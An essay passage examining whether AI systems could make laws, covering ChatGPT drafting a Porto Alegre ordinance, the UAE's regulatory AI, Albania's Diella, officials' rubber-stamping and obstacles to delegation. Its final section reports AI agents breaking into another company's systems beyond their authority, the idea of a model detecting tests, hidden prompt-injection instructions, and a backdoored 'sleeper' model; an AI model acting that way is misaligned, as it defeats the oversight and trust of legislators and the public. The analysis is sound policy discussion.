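It is less clear why a human must be present for every decision. Engin and colleagues approve of the older system in which a minister answered to parliament for everything her department did, although she had never heard of most of its decisions. If she can answer for an official she has never met, perhaps she could also answer for an AI that she chose to use and could switch off. They would probably reply that the official was a person who could also bear responsibility. But that would mean the minister's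 responsibility is not enough, and they would need to explain what the official's responsibility adds when parliament and the public deal only with the minister.

Their core might also cover nearly all lawmaking, since most laws use coercion, even if only a parking fine. They leave the exact boundary in each field for later work, and without it the principle gives little guidance on which laws an AI could make.

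Engin and colleagues recognise that a capable system makes human control harder to maintain, because the better it performs, the less reason anyone has to overrule it. The problem would be worst with an ideal AI, because legislators would have good reason to sign every bill it wrote and would in effect have delegated the decision. Engin and colleagues want institutions that keep human authority real, but if those institutions led legislators to overrule an ideal AI more often, people would usually get worse laws.

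## What governments have handed over, and the practical obstacles

No government is known to have given an AI system the final say over its laws. Many use AI to draft laws or to advise the people who make them, and Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. In all of these cases people still make the formal decision, although they do not always examine what they approve.

### Drafting

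In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT to write an ordinance to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the text to the council unchanged, without telling anyone that ChatGPT had written it, and all 36 councillors voted for it. He revealed its origin after it became law, explaining that his colleagues would have refused to consider it if they had known.

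ChatGPT drafted the ordinance, and the councillors decided whether to adopt it. Rosário chose the aim, and any other councillor could have read the short text and objected. But a draft can contain small value judgements. By Rosário's account, ChatGPT added a rule he had not asked for. The rule gave the city 30 days to replace a stolen meter and excused the household from its water bill if the city was late. Whether 30 days is fair to both the city and the household is a question about values, and the first answer to it came from ChatGPT.

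The council's president called the episode a dangerous precedent. But councillors often vote on texts they didn't write, including some written by lobbyists. Schneier and Sanders (2025) say in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that they may prefer a legislator who drafts bills with a trustworthy AI tool that only he controls to one who relies on lobbyists.

The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to use AI to help write new laws and propose changes to old ones. The system would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public service data to track each law's effects. The government expects this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. It also announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

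A system that suggests which laws to change, as well as drafting them, influences which problems ministers consider. The cabinet and the rulers of the seven emirates would still approve the laws. The plan is a poor example of a people delegating its lawmaking, because any power the rulers gave the system would not have come from voters. Emiratis elect only half the members of a national council whose role is mainly advisory.

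American agencies are using AI to write regulations. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a federal plan to have Google's Gemini help draft the supporting text for new rules. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warns that a judge can strike down a rule if the agency did not follow the required procedures. Supporting text is also meant to explain why officials made a rule, and if they decide first and have a model write the reasons afterwards, those reasons may have had no part in the decision.

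### Advice on thousands of documents

In preliminary figures for 2026 from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, 88 per cent of parliaments report using AI. This covers any use of AI, so a parliament that only transcribes speeches with it could count the same as one that uses it to analyse bills. Rey (2026), who cites the figure in *From Shadow to Institutional AI*, also describes "shadow AI", tools that members and staff use without their parliament's approval.

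Much of this use is sorting and summarising. Stokel-Walker reports that the Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, so that staff can compare them faster, and to flag possible attempts to delay a bill by flooding it with amendments. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found a mistake in gambling legislation. The mistake was costing the state about 2 million euros a month in tax from online casinos. The prime minister then suggested that parliament use AI to check bills. This kind of advice is the easiest to accept safely, because any lawyer can read the flagged clause and see whether the tool was right.

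Summaries of public opinion are harder to check. For a review of the water industry, British officials used a government tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses into themes. The government says this took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the work. That is about a second and a half per response, too little time to read them all. The experts may not have needed to, since a sample is enough to show whether the tool described the most common themes correctly.

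Checking a sample is much less likely to reveal that the tool has missed something rare. Suppose that 10 of the 50,000 responses warned of the same serious danger and the tool filed them under a general heading such as "safety". Experts reading a random 500 responses would have only about a one in ten chance of seeing any of those 10. Ministers would still make the decision, but without knowing that anyone had warned of the danger.

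### Albania's AI minister

In the best-known case of AI in government office, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system called Diella in September 2025 as a cabinet member that would oversee all government purchasing. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). A state agency had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta en trama de licitaciones*). Even the original plan gave Diella no part in making laws, but deciding who wins a contract can involve value judgements, such as how much more to pay for a bridge that will last longer.

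Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to annul the parts of two presidential decrees that mentioned Diella. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, so the decrees still make Rama responsible for setting up and running the system. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the court also said using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

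The court published its full reasons on 9 November. It described Diella as an AI platform that has no legal personality, cannot act independently and is not a member of the cabinet. Its purpose is to help process data on public contracts. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that responsibility for anything done with AI always stays with the official or body that holds the legal power, and that institutions must be able to suspend a system if someone might be manipulating its data.

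The court held that the decrees were not general rules of the kind it could review, and that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over powers. It did not rule on whether a machine could be a minister, but it reasoned that the eligibility rules for ministers do not apply to Diella, because Diella is not a person. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026), two dissenting judges agreed that Diella is not a person but concluded that presenting it as a minister therefore conflicted with the law, because a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility.

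Neither side thought Diella could hold the office, so the ruling resembles the objection that a machine's decision would not count. But the ruling rests on Albania's present constitution, which Albanians could amend.

Rama now describes Diella more modestly. Zëri's *Rama* (2026), a news report from Kosovo, quotes him telling the United Nations in September 2026 that no machine has democratic legitimacy. He said that every decision affecting the public needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be called to answer for it.

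The agency that developed Diella is under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation shows the weakness of Rama's original promise, even though it does not show that anyone misused Diella. A program that cannot take a bribe gives little protection if the people who run it can. A commentary in European Western Balkans (2025) had warned that the government controlled the data and that no independent body could examine how the system worked.

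### When officials approve what they have not examined

Roberta Metsola, the president of the European Parliament, gave a similar warning to its members in November 2026, telling them that they remain responsible for every decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* that officials are worried about a sharp rise in amendments written with AI, some of which refer to laws that do not exist. In one case, an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to prove it wrong.

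The tool probably produced that advice in seconds. When advice is much faster to produce than to check, members have to ignore most of it or accept some of it unchecked. A member who votes for an unexamined amendment because a tool recommended it has in practice delegated the decision, even though legally she has only taken advice.

There is evidence that people who can overrule a program sometimes accept its output with little scrutiny. In 2014, Polish job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks were free to change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they changed it in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, partly because they lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors. In the United States, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna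 had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a program over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

Officials do not always follow risk scores. After Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that they changed their decisions at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a computer fault gave child protection staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The staff had other information about each family, which may have helped them spot the errors.

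A low rate of overruling does not by itself show that officials are careless. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and an official overrules 10. If she examined the cases carefully, all 10 could be among the mistakes. If she picked them at random, she would probably have corrected one mistake or none. The rate is 1 per cent either way, so assessing her care requires knowing how many of the recommendations she overruled were wrong.

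A parliament could measure how well its members check AI-written amendments by planting mistakes, as airports test security staff by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images. For example, officials could write an amendment that cites an invented law, put it in a batch of AI-written ones, count how many members notice, and withdraw it before the vote. The method would work for mistakes of fact or law but not for value judgements, because officials could not plant a value judgement that every member would agree was a mistake.

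Parliaments disagree about how much checking to require. Rey reports that Mark Egge told a meeting of American state legislators that review should depend on the stakes and that requiring a human to check everything is becoming outdated. Chile's Chamber of Deputies requires a colour-coded label on every official document showing how much AI was involved, and nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source, however accurate it is. The European Parliament's staff must disclose when they have used AI, but its members do not yet have to.

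The POPVOX Foundation, which works on modernising legislatures, proposes permanently reserving some acts for people, including voting and signing. This would stop an AI system from casting a vote, but neither this rule nor a label saying that AI had helped would ensure that members had thought about the bill. Members also need either enough time and independent staff to check what they are voting on, or fewer texts to consider.

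### AI candidates and public opinion

Supporters have presented a few AI systems as candidates for election. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, in Japan, with a campaign built around a robot, and came third with about 4,000 votes. Denmark's Synthetic Party, led by a chatbot called Leader Lars, did not collect enough signatures to appear on the ballot in 2022. In Britain's 2024 general election, "AI Steve", for which the businessman Steve Endacott was the legal candidate, came last in Brighton Pavilion with 179 votes.

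Victor Miller came closest to offering voters a machine that would decide. He ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to carry out whatever a chatbot called VIC decided. He won 327 votes out of about 11,000. If he had won, he would have held the office himself and could have stopped obeying VIC at any time, so voters would have had only his word that it was in charge.

These election results look very different from the surveys. In IE University's 2021 survey, 51 per cent of Europeans supported reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI. It is easier to support an unspecified AI in a survey than to vote for a particular one. But small parties and unknown candidates usually do badly whatever they propose, so the election results do not prove that the survey was wrong.

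The survey also took place before the release of ChatGPT, so many respondents may have had little idea what such a system would be like. An AI with a few seats in parliament would have far less power than one that made all the laws. An earlier IE University survey, from 2019, found that only a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures do not show that support had doubled.

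More recent findings are mixed. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 surveys, people thought that chatbots could make better decisions for them than their representatives. But Stokel-Walker cites an August 2025 survey in which only 29 per cent of Britons trusted their government to use AI accurately and fairly. These findings are compatible, because people may trust a chatbot they use themselves more than one that a government uses on them. Low trust in politicians may also explain part of AI's appeal. In 11 of the 28 countries surveyed by the public relations firm Edelman, more people distrusted their government than trusted it.

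People seem to care who makes the final decision. In an experiment published in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany about different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. The participants thought politicians advised by AI would decide about as well as politicians alone, but they regarded decisions by AI alone as less legitimate. The experiment measured perceptions of legitimacy, which could be mistaken.

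Public support is not the same as legitimacy, partly because answering a survey does not authorise anyone to do anything. The 51 per cent were not considering an actual system, had heard no arguments against it and knew that nothing would follow from their answers. A referendum would overcome some of these problems, but any permanent handover would still raise questions about consent and the power to withdraw. Support still matters in practice, because a government that most people reject has to rely more on force.

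### Obstacles that better systems could remove

Unreliable judgement is the most obvious practical obstacle, and some of the unreliability is easy to remove. A program can check every law that an amendment cites against an official database, and anyone can repeat the check. Legal advice takes longer to verify, but lawyers can test a system on past questions with settled answers and publish its error rate. Better training could also stop a model's moral advice from changing with the wording of a question, and testers could confirm the improvement. None of these checks would show that the system weighs values well. Dahl points out that there is no agreed test of moral competence, and this would remain an obstacle even if a system had excellent judgement.

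AI systems also sometimes act outside their authority. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

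Training might eventually produce systems that always respect their limits, but no finite number of tests could prove that a system would do so in every situation, especially if it could tell when people were testing it. Restrictions on what a system can access are easier to verify. If a drafting system can only send text to a clerk, and a separate computer that it cannot access publishes the laws, security experts can inspect the connections between the two machines. An AI that made laws by itself would need the power to put them into effect, so a government could use this protection only if it kept part of the decision for people.

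People can also manipulate what a system reads. Stokel-Walker warns that a foreign state or a pressure group could flood a consultation with thousands of plausible responses. An AI tool for objecting to planning applications already exists in Britain. Somebody could also hide instructions in a document to make a model describe the author's proposal more favourably. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggests allowing each citizen one response. A government could enforce this by checking identities, and auditors could confirm that nobody had responded twice. Citizens would have less privacy, however, which might deter a worker from criticising her employer.

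Identity checks would not show whether the views were people's own. A citizen might use AI to express what she already thought, or she might submit a campaign's text that she had barely read, and the two responses could look the same. Officials could instead invite a random sample of citizens to respond, which would make flooding much harder. Hidden instructions are a more technical problem. Developers can test a system against known tricks, but someone could still invent a new one.

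The last obstacle is control by the company that trains the model. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist at the Hertie School, points out that if a government depends on a model, a breakdown, a sudden change to the model or pressure from its supplier could alter the government's decisions. Miller's campaign faced this problem on a small scale when OpenAI cut off his access to ChatGPT, which VIC ran on, saying he had broken its rules. If VIC had been running a city, OpenAI could have suspended the system making the city's decisions.

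A parliament can avoid some of this dependence by running a model on its own computers. The supplier then can't withdraw or change the parliament's copy, and technicians can check that the file hasn't changed by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's. The European Parliament is building such a platform for sensitive work, although members can still use commercial tools for other tasks.

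The fingerprint would not show what the company had trained the model to do. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023, and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. A company could in principle train a model to draft laws fairly except when a bill affected the company, and ordinary tests might never reveal the bias. Publishing the training data and methods would help, if independent experts could afford to repeat the training and compare the results. A state could also train its own model, but voters would then have to trust the state's engineers instead of a company's. An opposition party would have good reason to ask who had chosen the training data.
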